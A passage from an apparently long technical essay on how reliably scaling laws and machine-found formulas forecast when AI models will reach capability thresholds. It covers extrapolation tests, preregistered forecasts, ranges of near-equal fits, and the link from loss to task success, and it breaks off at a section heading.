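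The case for formulas is that a program that finds the correct one will also get the right values outside the range it was fitted on, as *Exactness at Inference* (2026) points out with the example of x². An ordinary neural network that has learned x² over some range only approximates it there, and can be badly wrong outside that range.

Experiments mostly support this. *UniSymNet* (2025) compared formula-finding programs with a neural network and another standard machine-learning method on intervals twice as long as the training range. All fitted the training data well, but the formulas did better outside the training range. *ViSymRe* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2024) also doubled the range, but added a little noise to the training data. The neural network and two other standard methods again fitted well inside the training range and much worse outside it. The formulas did better overall, but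 most of the formula-finding programs had fitted some of the noise, and their typical error was significantly higher outside the range than inside.

The penalty on complexity also affects how well formulas extrapolate. In *Transformer-based Planning for Symbolic Regression*, Shojaee, Meidani and colleagues (2023) tested a program called TPSR on 400 invented functions, with four settings of the penalty. With no penalty, the formulas fitted the training data best and averaged 67 nodes, compared with 40 under a light penalty. But they did worse than the lightly penalised formulas once the test inputs were spread more than eight times as widely as the training inputs. A test on double the range would probably have missed this. With a heavy penalty, the formulas were too simple to fit well.

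Good performance inside the range can hide a complete failure outside it. Garmaev, Gauché and Fink (2026), in *Complex Equation Learner*, gave PySR 128 exact points from each of ten formulas, with inputs between −2 and 2, and tested it on inputs up to twice as far from zero. On nine of the formulas, PySR's mean squared error outside the range was at most 0.00025. On the tenth it was 2.1. Inside the range, the failure looked no different from a success:

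| True formula | Error inside the range | Error outside the range |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of two linear expressions | 0.00004 | 0.000000000002 |
| Ratio of two quadratic expressions | 0.00005 | 2.1 |

These are averages over five runs, so one bad run could account for the 2.1. A developer who ran the search once could still have gotten that run.

Ramlan and Kronberger (2025), in *Can Synthetic Data Improve Symbolic Regression Extrapolation Performance?*, found more reassuring results on six datasets, where good interpolation almost always went with good extrapolation. However, they counted the sparsest regions of the data as extrapolation, and predicting there is much easier than predicting far beyond all the data. They also tried adding another model's predictions to the data in those regions. This reduced the formulas' extrapolation error in 31 of 48 cases, so it wasn't reliable.

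Adding a language model doesn't remove the problem. All the systems that Shojaee and colleagues tested on LLM-SRBench, including LaSR, had larger errors outside the original range, and the gap was wider in chemistry and biology than in physics and materials science. Systems that recovered more of the correct formulas also extrapolated better. Wang and colleagues report results for LLM-SR, a system in which a language model writes candidate formulas as code. On a bacterial growth problem, its error outside the original range was 0.17 with an 8-billion-parameter model and about 1,900 with a 1-billion-parameter one, on a scale where always guessing the average scores 1.

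A machine-found formula tends to predict better outside its fitted range than a neural network does, and a formula with the correct form does much better still. But a reviewer doesn't know whether a given formula has the correct form, and several of these experiments only doubled the range, while forecasts about AI often go ten or a hundred times beyond the data.

### Predicting the next generation

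To test whether a law still holds when developers change how they build models, the reviewer can fit it to models released before some date and check its predictions for later models. Holding out the largest models doesn't test this.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, ran such a test with thousands of openly available models and six benchmarks. They estimated how high a score a developer could reach with a given amount of pretraining computation, after the further training common at the time. For each benchmark they fitted an S-curve that should lie above 98 percent of the scores. They divided the models into four periods, the last ending in March 2025, fitted a curve to each of the first three and tested it on the period that followed. They measured the error as the difference, in percentage points, between 98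 percent and the share of models that fell below the curve.

| Type of curve | Error in the same period | Error in the next period |
|---|---|---|
| One constant, ignoring computation | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| A separate constant for each band of computation | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Flexible rising curve | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| S-curve | 1.8 | 2.2 |

The separate constants best matched the period they were fitted on, but both smoother curves predicted the next period better. A developer who chose by fit alone would have chosen the constants and made worse predictions.

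On four of the six benchmarks, the error stayed within 2 percentage points. But only 2 percent of models should score above the curve, so an error of 2 points can mean that twice as many models beat it as expected, and a safety forecast is mostly about those models. The curve failed mainly on difficult mathematics problems, where scores kept rising for reasons other than computation. In a separate estimate, the highest score expected of a 13-billion-parameter model on these problems rose from 3 percent among the earliest models in the dataset to 94 percent among the latest. Some of that rise may come from training models of the same size on more data.

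Zhang and colleagues tested each curve on later models, but only at levels of computation that the earlier models also covered. The tests therefore extrapolated in time but not in scale, and most extended only about three months ahead. In a longer test, they evaluated 2,400 more models, released up to March 2026. The old curves still lay above the best scores on most benchmarks, and mathematics was again the main exception.

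Climate scientists have already run this kind of test on a set of mined relationships. The relationships are used to estimate climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Climate models give different values for it, and in 2013 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave a range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C. To narrow the range, researchers look for something measurable today, such as a property of clouds, that tracks sensitivity across the models. If they plot it against sensitivity and the models fall close to a line, they can measure it in the real world and read the sensitivity off the line. This relationship, called an emergent constraint, is an empirical law usually fitted to only a few dozen data points, one per climate model.

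In *Statistical significance of climate sensitivity predictors obtained by data mining*, Caldwell, Bretherton and colleagues (2014) used an automated search to test 41,741 possible predictors of climate sensitivity in CMIP5, the generation of climate models then current. Ordinary significance tests were misleading because the models are not independent, and neither are neighbouring places, seasons or related variables. Once the researchers allowed for this, chance could explain all the relationships they had tested. They concluded that data mining is a good way to find candidates, which researchers should then test against a physical explanation.

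Schlund, Lauer and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent constraints on equilibrium climate sensitivity in CMIP5*, tested 11 published constraints on CMIP6, the next generation of models. None of the constraints had been derived from these models. Nearly all of the relationships became weaker, many of them much weaker. The ranges of sensitivity they implied were 51 percent wider on average, and the best estimates were 12 percent higher. The likely cause was a change in how the models represent clouds. More of the new models were highly sensitive, but the measurable quantities hadn't changed to match. Schlund and colleagues add that some of the original relationships may have been accidental or based on too few models.

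Researchers had proposed these 11 constraints one at a time, usually with a physical argument, rather than taking them straight from a search, but most still weakened. The physical arguments were often poor. *Evaluating Emergent Constraints on Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity* (Caldwell, Zelinka and Klein, 2018) examined 19 constraints and found that the original explanation held up for only four. An explanation offered for an AI scaling law deserves the same scrutiny. The test of the 11 constraints was also limited because it compared them with newer models, and nobody can yet compare them with the eventual warming.

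### Registering the forecast in advance

Even when researchers test on past data split by date, they already know how things turned out and can drop a method that would have failed. Publishing a forecast before the result exists prevents this.

In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues published such a forecast in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. One of their targets was SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems for AI agents to fix. They first compared six forecasting methods on 38 past models. The method they chose uses a straight line to predict a model's Elo rating from its release date, then an S-curve to predict its benchmark score from that rating. Elo ratings are calculated from people's choices between chatbots' answers. The chosen method's typical error on past models was 9.5 percentage points, compared with a range of 8.2 to 19.7 across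 all six.

The forecasts for January 2026 were 87 percent for the best agents, with carefully designed tools and prompts, and 54 percent for models with a simple set of tools. The highest score from a leading developer by then was 80.9 percent, which Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The 87 percent forecast was about 6 points too high, which is fairly good. The best public score cited for a model available at the time of the forecast was 62.2 percent, so a forecast of no change would have missed by about 19 points.

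The second forecast was about 20 points too low. The same model scored 74.4 percent with mini-SWE-agent, a very simple set of tools. The comparison isn't exact, because the forecast assumed no extra computation while the model works on a problem, and newer models reason at length before acting. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that this change might make their forecasts too low. They also forecast that the best agents would reach 90 percent around March 2026, and in April Anthropic reported 93.9 percent for Claude Mythos Preview. But their 95 percent interval for that date ran from October 2025 to September 2027, so the actual date was likely to fall inside it.

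The forecast got the best score roughly right but was wrong about how much of that score depended on elaborate tools. Someone who read only the headline figure would have missed this error. It matters more for a safety forecast than the best score does, because it concerns what people can do with a model without much effort.

Earthquake science has a more developed system for testing forecasts. In the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), which began in California in 2007, researchers submit forecasts to a testing centre before the forecast period starts and can't change them afterwards. Each forecast divides a region into cells and gives the number of earthquakes expected in each, by magnitude. The centre compares the forecasts with an official earthquake catalogue, using rules agreed beforehand.

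Some of the tests check a forecast on its own, for example whether it had about the right total number of earthquakes and put them in the right places. Others compare two forecasts, A and B, by the average information gain per earthquake:

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \ln\frac{\lambda_A(k)}{\lambda_B(k)} - \frac{N_A - N_B}{n}$$

n is the number of earthquakes that happened, λ(k) is the number a forecast expected in the cell where earthquake k struck, and N is the total it expected. Suppose 30 earthquakes happen and forecasts A and B each expected 30 in total, but A expected twice as many as B in each cell where one struck. A's gain over B is ln 2, or 0.69. If A had instead doubled B's figure in every cell, it would have expected 60 in total, and its gain would be 0.69 − 1 = −0.31. The last term stops a forecaster from scoring well by predicting earthquakes everywhere.

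Even a careful system collects evidence slowly. The forerunner of CSEP ran a five-year test in California, from 2006 to 2010, with 7,682 cells. Lee, Turcotte and colleagues (2011) report in *Results of the Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models (RELM) test of earthquake forecasts in California* that California had 31 earthquakes large enough to count in that period. Sixteen of them could be linked to another of the 31, a magnitude 7.2 earthquake in April 2010, so the test contained far fewer than 31 independent events.

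AI developers could copy most of this with little effort. Before a training run, the developer would give an outside body the formula with its constants, the predicted loss or score, the exact version of the benchmark, the tools the model may use and the scoring rule. It would also submit the standard law's prediction as a baseline. A good record would take years to build, because large training runs are rare and forecasts for models from one developer tend to share errors, as forecasts for linked earthquakes do. This is a reason to start with smaller runs, which finish more often.

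### How far a passed test reaches

Passing one of these tests justifies some trust in a law, but a reasonable rule is to forecast no farther beyond the data, as a ratio, than the law has already predicted correctly. Suppose a developer fits a law to runs of up to 10^21 operations and it correctly predicts a run of 10^22, which is 10 times larger. After refitting the law to all the runs, the developer can use it to forecast a run of 10^23, but not one of 3 × 10^24, which is 300 times larger than any run in the data.

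Random errors in a forecast grow with its distance from the fitted range. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) shows that when the loss floor is known, the logarithm of a power-law forecast is a weighted sum of the logarithms of the measurements, with the most weight on the smallest and largest models. Because of these weights, a developer who can repeat only a few runs should repeat those two. If five models are spaced by equal ratios over a hundredfold range, a 1 percent error in the largest model's loss above the floor causes a 1 percent error in a forecast 10 times beyond that model, and a 1.6 percent error at 300 times. The error grows slowly, with the logarithm of the distance, as *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) also notes.

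The bigger danger is a wrong formula that still looks right at the shorter distance. Suppose the standard law is true, with the corrected constants, a floor of 1.82 and 20 tokens per parameter, but a search returns a simple power law with a floor of 1.90. If this formula matches the true losses at 400 million and 1.6 billion parameters, it is off by only about 0.1 percent halfway between them. The table shows how it performs beyond the largest model.

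| Size relative to the largest model | True loss | Wrong law's prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.082 | 2.107 | 1.2% |
| 30 times | 1.996 | 2.033 | 1.8% |
| 100 times | 1.934 | 1.982 | 2.5% |
| 300 times | 1.896 | 1.953 | 3.0% |

An error of 1.2 percent at 10 times the size of the largest model would count as a success in many published tests. But if the capability threshold corresponds to a loss of 1.90, the wrong law predicts that no model will ever reach it, when under the true law a model about 260 times the size of the largest one does.

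The distance beyond the fitted range has to be in the same unit for the test and the forecast. With a fixed number of training tokens per parameter, a model 10 times larger takes 100 times the computation to train, so a test at 100 times the computation covers only a 10-fold increase in model size. Distance in time has to be compared separately. Pimpale and colleagues forecast 11 months ahead, but some of the periods on which they tested their methods lasted only two months. They acknowledge that they had little evidence about how the methods perform over longer periods.

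The rule allows long-range forecasts, which answers the objection that it is too cautious. A developer that has made a successful prediction over a long distance can forecast over a similar distance, provided it keeps the same training methods. For example, the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computation. Another developer, with another formula, can't rely on that result. The objection that the rule is too lenient is harder to answer. The Titius–Bode rule held for Uranus, at twice Saturn's distance from the Sun, and then failed for Neptune, which is only 1.6 times as far out as Uranus. A successful forecast over some distance is necessary before relying on a law over that distance, but it doesn't guarantee that the next forecast will be right.

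A developer who needs to forecast a run 300 times larger than its largest so far could train more small models. It could then fit the law over a wide enough range using only models with less than a three-hundredth of the largest run's computation, and test it on the largest run. Small runs cost little, but very small models may follow a different law. Alternatively, the developer could train one more model partway to the target. A run 10 times larger than the current largest would test the law again at a thirtieth of the cost of the target run, which would then be only 30 times larger than the largest run tested.

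## Reporting every forecast the data allow

Even a law that has passed its tests gives only one forecast. Other constants, or another formula, may fit the same models almost as well but forecast something quite different, and a reviewer who sees only the best fit can't tell whether they do. The developer should therefore report the range of forecasts from the best fit and all those nearly as good, in the units the decision depends on.

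### How near-equal fits part ways

The constants in a scaling law can compensate for one another. Across the measured sizes, a steeper power law can make up for a loss floor that is set too high, and a shallower one for a floor that is set too low. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* notes that uncertainty about the floor is coupled to uncertainty about the law's amplitude and slope.

The table shows three laws that agree exactly at 400 million and 1.6 billion parameters, with 20 training tokens per parameter. The middle row is the standard law with the corrected constants. The last column gives the computation needed to reach a loss of 2.00, as a multiple of what the 1.6-billion-parameter model used.

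| Loss floor | Exponent on model size | Predicted loss at 800 million parameters | Computation for a loss of 2.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.70 | 0.31 | 2.592 | 290 times |
| 1.82 | 0.36 | 2.589 | 800 times |
| 1.90 | 0.40 | 2.586 | 3,800 times |

At 800 million parameters, the first and last laws differ by only 0.2 percent, which a little noise could hide. But their estimates of the computation needed to reach a loss of 2.00 differ 13-fold. One more run, with ten times the computation of the largest so far, would separate the laws by about 1.1 percent.

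Near Chinchilla's scale, loss falls very slowly as computation grows. Under the corrected standard law, lowering the loss by 1 percent takes about twice the computation, lowering it by 3 percent takes 14 times, and lowering it by 4.7 percent takes 146 times. Two forecasts that predict similar losses can therefore differ by years on when a given loss will be reached.

### What the usual fitting procedure can miss

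Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured this problem on real scaling ladders. They began with the usual way of fitting the standard law, which comes from Hoffmann and colleagues:

1. The analyst chooses a grid of starting values for the five constants. Hoffmann and colleagues used 4,500 combinations.
2. From each starting point, an optimiser adjusts the constants step by step until it can't improve the fit any further.
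3. The analyst keeps the best of the results.

The procedure scores each fit by its Huber loss. This loss squares errors below about 0.1 percent but counts larger ones only in proportion to their size, so a few bad training runs can't dominate the fit.

The optimiser can get stuck at a local minimum, where no small change to the constants improves the fit, even though a very different set would fit better. The procedure also doesn't show how much better another fit might be. More starting points usually help, but on a ladder from Meta's Llama 3 models, 32 starting points gave a better fit than 3,125.

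The choice of starting point for a fit can also make a published law look confirmed. When Li and colleagues refitted the Chinchilla data for their survey *(Mis)Fitting*, they ran one fit that started only from the constants Hoffmann and colleagues had published. They got almost the same constants back, even though the full grid of starting points led to a better fit.

### Branch and bound

Mlodozeniec and Frei's alternative is branch and bound, a method that rules out whole regions of constants at once. It starts with a "box", which is a range of values for each constant. To find out quickly how well any law in the box could fit, they rewrite the formula. For a law with one input x, such as model size, it becomes

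$$L = E + C\,r^{\,s}, \qquad s = \ln\frac{x}{x_{\min}}$$

Here x_min is the smallest value in the ladder, C is the size of the power-law term at that value, and r is e to the power of minus the exponent. This is the same law with different parameters, and it is useful because raising E, C or r never lowers the prediction for any model in the ladder. The lowest and highest predictions in the box therefore come from setting all three parameters to their lowest and highest values.

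Suppose E is between 1.7 and 1.8, C is between 1.0 and 1.2, and the exponent is between 0.3 and 0.4. For a model ten times the size of the smallest, every law in this box predicts a loss between 2.10 and 2.40. If the measured loss was 2.50, every prediction is at least 4 percent too low. Combining the smallest possible errors at each model size in the ladder gives a lower bound on the fitting error of any law in the box.

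The program discards a box if this bound is worse than the best fit found so far. Otherwise it splits the box in two and checks each half. It stops when no remaining box could improve on the best fit by more than a chosen tolerance. If the original box contained the best constants, the result is guaranteed to be within that tolerance of the best possible fit.

A second search bounds the forecast. The program discards boxes that can't contain a near-equal fit and always examines the box with the highest possible forecast next. When that box contains only near-equal fits, its forecast is the upper end of the range. A matching search finds the lower end, and the forecasts of all near-equal fits lie within this range.

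For a law with three constants, Mlodozeniec and Frei found each end of the forecast range in under a minute, but the worst-case computation grows exponentially with the number of constants. For the standard law, which has five, they could bound the best possible fit, but bounding the forecasts at a tight tolerance required more computation than they had.

### How far the forecasts spread

Their most striking result comes from synthetic data they designed to be ambiguous. They joined two power laws with different exponents, took ten points between 10^17 and 10^21 operations, and added 2 percent noise. Then they fitted a single power law with a floor. Two fits had errors within 1 percent of the lowest possible, but their estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss at 300 times the training range differed 74.6-fold.

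The guaranteed range in this example doesn't contain the true loss. At 300 times the training range, every near-equal fit forecasts a loss between 0.120 and 0.239, but the formula that generated the data gives about 0.045. Branch and bound covers all the near-equal fits of one functional form, and here the form was wrong. A reviewer could have noticed this, because even the best fit missed the ten points by about 6 percent on average, far more than the noise would explain.

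The results on real data are more relevant to forecasting. Mlodozeniec and Frei took four published ladders of 81 to 149 training runs each and fitted the standard law to each ladder from 3,125 starting points. They then searched for other constants that fit at least as well but gave the highest or lowest forecast at 300 times the largest run. The computation needed for a given loss differed between the two extremes by a factor of 14 on the ladder with the narrowest range and 146 on the ladder with the widest. The true ranges could be wider, because the search was not guaranteed to find the extremes.

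These figures reflect both real ambiguity and poor optimisation. Branch and bound showed that the usual fits had errors 2 to 180 percent above the lowest possible. A poor fit is easier to match, so "at least as good" includes rivals that a better fit would exclude. When Mlodozeniec and Frei used 32,768 starting points, the ranges generally narrowed.

But poor optimisation can't explain the whole range. On one real ladder, the usual fit's error was only about 2 percent above the lowest possible, and every ladder had a range of at least 14-fold. So on that ladder, fits within about 2 percent of the best still differ by at least 14-fold. Nobody yet knows how much of the 146-fold range would remain with better fitting.

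The best fit can still be right when the range is wide. Delphi, one of the four ladders, has seven larger runs that its developers held out, the largest with about 275 times the computation of any run in the fit. Their report, cited in Marin Community's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* (2026), is titled "Scaling Laws That Extrapolate 300× Past the Fit". The law in *Predict before you train* also held at 113 times the fitted computation. A test like this rules out any near-equal fits that fail it, so the developer should add the new runs to the data and recalculate the range.

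The choice of tolerance needs a justification too, because "within 1 percent of the best fit" isn't a confidence level. Suppose the noise is independent and bell-shaped, and the analyst measures squared error. With five constants fitted to a ladder of 20 models, an ordinary 95 percent interval would include fits with errors up to about 30 percent above the minimum. With 100 models, the limit would be about 4 percent. A 1 percent tolerance would therefore leave out many plausible fits to a small ladder. Mlodozeniec and Frei point out that each measurement in their ladders comes from a single training run, and that repeating the runs could change both the best fit and the range. Repeated runs would show how much noise there is, and therefore how large the tolerance should be.

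### Converting the range to years

We can convert a range in computation into a range in time if we know how fast training computation is growing. If it grows by a factor g each year, it takes ln F / ln g years to grow by a factor of F. According to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI, training computation for frontier language models grows fivefold a year, with a 90 percent interval of four to six times for the growth since 2020.

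| Growth in computation per year | Time to cover a 14-fold range | Time to cover a 146-fold range |
|---|---|---|
| 6 times | 1.5 years | 2.8 years |
| 5 times (current estimate) | 1.6 years | 3.1 years |
| 4 times | 1.9 years | 3.6 years |
| 3.6 times | 2.1 years | 3.9 years |
| 2.5 times | 2.9 years | 5.4 years |

The last two rows show what might happen if growth slows. Part of the current growth comes from longer training runs, whose length increases about 1.4-fold a year. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, and expects developers to reach that limit around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, fivefold growth would drop to about 3.6-fold, unless developers made up for it with more chips. The 2.5-fold rate is Josh You's estimate, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, of the annual growth in the computing power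 of AI chips sold each quarter. The largest training runs can grow faster than chip sales only temporarily, by taking a bigger share of the chips.

These times are the full gap between the earliest and latest forecasts. Suppose computation keeps growing at its current rate, and the earliest forecast among laws that fit the data almost equally well puts a threshold at the start of 2028. The latest forecast would then be August 2029 if the range is 14-fold, or early 2031 if it is 146-fold. A forecast that covers a 300-fold increase in computation looks about 3.5 years ahead at this rate, so the wider range is nearly as long as the forecast period.

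### When the form is uncertain too

So far the range has covered different constants in one formula. A search that returns several formulas adds another source of disagreement, and *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?* (Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues, 2022) gives enough detail to see how much it adds. Geiping and colleagues studied augmentation, which means training an image classifier on altered copies of its images, such as mirrored ones. To express the benefit as a number of extra images, they needed a curve relating accuracy to the number of training images. They used a power law, then ran PySR on results from models trained without augmentation to see whether another form would change their conclusions.

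The table gives the predicted accuracy from each of the four reported formulas, where x is the number of images. The measurements ran from 1,000 to 192,000 images.

| Formula | 48,000 images | 192,000 images | 1.92 million images | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x^0.061 − 1.27 | 66.6% | 83.8% | 116% | None |
| 0.867 − 10,799/(x + 17,236) | 70.1% | 81.5% | 86.1% | 86.7% |
| 0.898 × exp(−1.35/(0.000168x + 1)^0.761) | 69.8% | 81.7% | 88.3% | 89.8% |
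| 0.171^(0.617/(0.000145x + 1)^0.769) − 0.104 | 69.8% | 81.7% | 88.2% | 89.6% |

The first formula is easy to reject because it predicts an accuracy above 100 percent for more than about 640,000 images. The other three agree to within 0.4 percentage points at both sizes inside the measured range, but they differ on when accuracy will reach 87 percent. The last two predict this at about 830,000 and 860,000 images, while the second predicts that accuracy will always stay below 87 percent.

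Geiping and colleagues found no major change in their conclusions whichever formula they used. This was reasonable for their purpose, because most of their comparisons were at dataset sizes close to those they had measured. A threshold forecast from the same data would have depended almost entirely on the formula. The search found the second formula only because they had removed exponentials and powers from the permitted operations, so whether the forecasts included "never" depended on the search settings.

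A wider search usually widens the range because each new form brings its own near-equal fits. But a form that fits much better than the rest raises the standard and can exclude fits that used to qualify. A ladder may not show which form fits better, however. If every model in it has 20 tokens per parameter and the exponents for size and data are equal, the standard law and the version from Videau and colleagues with an extra exponent can make identical predictions for the entire ladder. Their predictions differ for a model of the same size trained on ten times as much data. If the size and data penalties were initially equal, and loss above the floor falls along the ladder as model size to the power of −0.36, the standard law predicts that this loss will drop by 28 percent. The other law, with the extra exponent set to 0.4, predicts a drop of 21 percent.

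Decisions made before and during fitting add further disagreement. Li and colleagues fitted laws to three sets of models, changing one decision at a time:

- With only models trained on at most 18 tokens per parameter, the fitted law recommended fewer than 18 for runs above 10^22 operations. With only models trained on at least 22, it recommended more than 22.
- Leaving out models larger than about 100 million parameters caused a major shift in the recommended ratio.
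- On one of the datasets, not counting the parameters that represent individual tokens gave substantially different laws, and the gap grew with scale.
- Changing the measure of fitting error had a smaller effect, though the recommendations still covered a wide range.

In another fit, the form that Kaplan and colleagues had used repeatedly gave a single data point as the recommended training set size. A fit like this, or a formula that predicts 116 percent accuracy, should not set either end of the range. Developers should remove fits that fail the earlier checks before they calculate the range.

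Readers of most scaling studies couldn't calculate a range themselves. Of the 51 papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, only 28 describe their curve-fitting method, 19 provide the analysis code, and 17 provide the scores or the models.

### Averaging formulas or reporting the extremes

Reporting the extremes treats every near-equal fit alike, even though some are more plausible than others. The alternative is to average the formulas' forecasts, giving more weight to formulas with shorter descriptions. If three formulas have description lengths 0, 1 and 2 nats above the shortest, their weights are 67, 24 and 9 percent.

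Suppose the first formula predicts that a model will cross a threshold in 2028, the second predicts 2030, and the third predicts that it never will. These forecasts have no average date, but the formulas' weights give a 67 percent chance of a crossing by the end of 2029 and a 91 percent chance by the end of 2031. Reporting only the extremes, 2028 and never, would omit these probabilities, which a planner can use to compare the consequences of acting early with those of acting late.

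The highest and lowest forecasts also depend heavily on which formulas the developer includes. A search over enough formulas will find one that fits the data and gives almost any chosen forecast. A developer who wants a narrow range can get one by trying fewer forms or tightening the tolerance. Fixing the tolerance and the search settings before seeing any forecasts would prevent this.

Averaging weights formulas by how well they fit inside the range of the data, but the formulas disagree outside it. In the test on synthetic galaxy data, averaging would have given the true formula only about 1/540 of the winner's weight. Reporting the range of forecasts from all formulas within 7 nats of the best would have included the true formula's forecast. When there is too much noise for any method to recover the true formula, the weights will favour a wrong one however carefully the analyst calculates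 them.

Averaging can also count the same forecast more than once. The last two formulas for image accuracy are almost the same curve, so weighting the three plausible formulas equally would give that curve two thirds of the total. A program that returns many variants of one formula would make this worse. Grouping formulas by their forecasts before weighting them reduces the problem, but someone must then decide how similar two forecasts must be to count as one.

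Mlodozeniec and Frei favour reporting the whole range over picking one curve. They also mention a method that weights several distinct groups of fits to find the next training run that should reduce uncertainty the most for its cost. Averaging suits this purpose well because bad weights would lead only to an uninformative run.

A threshold forecast should give the earliest and latest dates first, because the earliest date shows how soon the safeguards might be needed. The developer should also report the best-fit date, the tolerance and the forms searched, and should add the weighted probabilities if the noise is known well enough to calculate them. If the earliest date comes from a formula with very little weight, the report should give that weight so that whoever sets the safeguards can decide whether to plan for that date.

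## Getting from predicted loss to a dangerous capability

The forecasts so far have used a loss value, such as 1.90 or 2.00, as a stand-in for a capability threshold. A real threshold describes something a model can do, such as helping a novice make a weapon, so a forecaster also has to work out how well a model with a given loss would do at that task.

This makes the usual forecast a two-step calculation. A scaling law predicts a future model's loss from the computation used to train it. A second curve, fitted to existing models, then predicts the model's score on a task from its loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, explain why forecasters go through loss at all. Early attempts to predict task scores directly from computation, model size or amount of data often gave noisy results, and many later studies found the relationship with loss more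 stable. A common choice for the second curve is

$$y = a\,e^{cx} + b$$

where y is the score, x is the loss on a validation text (one kept out of training), and a, b and c are fitted constants. If one plots the scores against e^(cx) instead of x, they fall on a straight line, which the forecaster can extend to lower losses.

### How a small error in loss grows

Suppose that a developer must add safeguards once a model succeeds in half its attempts at some dangerous task, and that success follows an S-curve in loss, L:

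$$\text{success rate} = \frac{1}{1+e^{(L-1.935)/0.01}}$$

With these invented numbers and the standard law near Chinchilla's scale, success rises from 10 to 90 percent as computation grows about eightfold, which takes a little over a year at the current fivefold annual growth.

The scaling law predicts a loss of 1.95 for the developer's next model, so the forecast is a success rate of 18 percent. The table shows what the true rate would be if one or both steps were off by 1 percent.

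| Error in the forecast | True loss | Loss at which models succeed half the time | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9500 | 1.9350 | 18% |
| Loss is 1 percent higher than predicted | 1.9695 | 1.9350 | 3% |
| Loss is 1 percent lower than predicted | 1.9305 | 1.9350 | 61% |
| Models succeed at a loss 1 percent higher than thought | 1.9500 | 1.9544 | 61% |
| Both of the last two | 1.9305 | 1.9544 | 92% |

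A 1 percent error is small for a scaling law, but here it is enough to take the model across the threshold. The forecaster would have predicted that crossing it would take about twice the computation of the planned run, or another five months of growth. The two errors can also cancel, but forecasters can't rely on that.

An error of 0.01 in predicted loss changes the predicted success rate by about 25 percentage points near the middle of this curve, but by almost nothing far from the middle. A forecaster who has tested the method only on models that nearly always fail can therefore get excellent results and learn little about the method's accuracy near the threshold.

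The second curve is also hard to fit before any model does well, because different curves can fit the same handful of successes. If the best existing model has a loss of 1.99, it succeeds about once in 250 attempts. A wider S-curve centred on 1.90 gives the same success rate for that model, but it predicts a 4.5 percent success rate for the next one instead of 18 percent. It also puts the threshold at about seven times as much computation.

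Mistakes in tuning the small models carry through both steps. *Small-Scale Experiments* found no visible scaling law when only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings were tried at each model size, but found an accurate one with 256. It warns that task forecasts inherit these tuning problems and add problems from later training stages and from the evaluations themselves.

A success curve can be steep because the task has many steps, all of which have to go right. A model that gets each step right 97 percent of the time completes a 100-step task in 5 percent of attempts. At 99 percent per step it completes 37 percent, and at 99.5 percent it completes 61 percent. Forecasters can often do better by predicting the success rate on single steps, which weaker models also complete some of the time, and then calculating the rate for the whole task. This calculation assumes that steps fail independently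 and that the model can't fix a mistake, which is often untrue of agents. Lourie and colleagues note that a different measure of success removes some apparent jumps in ability but not others.

### How often task scores follow loss

Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues, including well-known tests of reading and common sense. Scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of the tasks (39 percent). Among the other 28, some scores fell as models improved, and some rose and then fell, or fell and then rose. Others were very noisy, showed no trend, or jumped suddenly in a way that is hard to extrapolate.

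The choice of validation text also mattered. One comparison used models trained on either C4 or RedPajama, two web corpora. When loss was measured on text from C4, both groups had the same relationship between loss and score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. When it was measured on computer code, the models trained on C4 scored much higher at the same loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the RedPajama models looked better when loss was measured on C4, and the C4 models looked better when it was measured on code. Only the measured losses had changed, because loss measures how well a model predicts a particular text, and a model can be relatively good at predicting web pages and relatively poor at predicting code.

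Lourie and colleagues then compared ten tasks that appear in two separate studies, using the same validation text for both. Three tasks scaled differently. CommonsenseQA scores followed a clean trend in one study but did not move steadily in one direction in the other, which offered fewer answer choices. BoolQ showed no trend in one study, but only because that study's models covered too narrow a range of losses.

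The 39 percent figure is the share of tasks that closely fit one family of curves, for one set of models, not the chance that a forecast will succeed. An S-curve might describe some of the sudden jumps well once enough models are past them. Lourie and colleagues say their finding applies "under current practice". They compare the problem to training neural networks, which was unreliable until researchers learned how to do it, and allow that better measurement might solve it. They add that the two sets of experiments they used could share an unknown bias.

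Still, a forecaster can't assume that a dangerous task will be among the predictable ones. Symbolic regression makes it easier to assume this without noticing, because the program returns a formula whether or not the task score has a trend. The simple check on shuffled data was too easy a test for loss, but it is useful here, since a task score may have no trend.

### When loss does track capability

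There is also good evidence that loss and capability are closely linked. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found in 2025 that models with the same pretraining loss have the same capabilities as long as they were pretrained on the same data, even if they differ in size, architecture, training settings or tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens). *Small-Scale Experiments*, which shares two authors with the paper that gave the 39 percent figure, relies on this result.

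The two findings are compatible. If one model reaches a loss of 1.93 and can do a task, the correspondence implies that another model trained on the same data to the same loss can do it too. But the correspondence can't be used to predict what a model with a loss of 1.90 will be able to do if no such model exists yet. *Small-Scale Experiments* likewise states that the correspondence holds even for capabilities that are hard to know in advance.

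So the correspondence is very useful for comparing ways to train a model, where the method with the lower loss is better. It is less useful for a safety forecast, which usually concerns a loss that no model has reached. The condition about data is also hard to meet, because developers often change their data between generations. And the result describes models straight after pretraining, while the models that people use have had much more training.

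### The dispute over common limits

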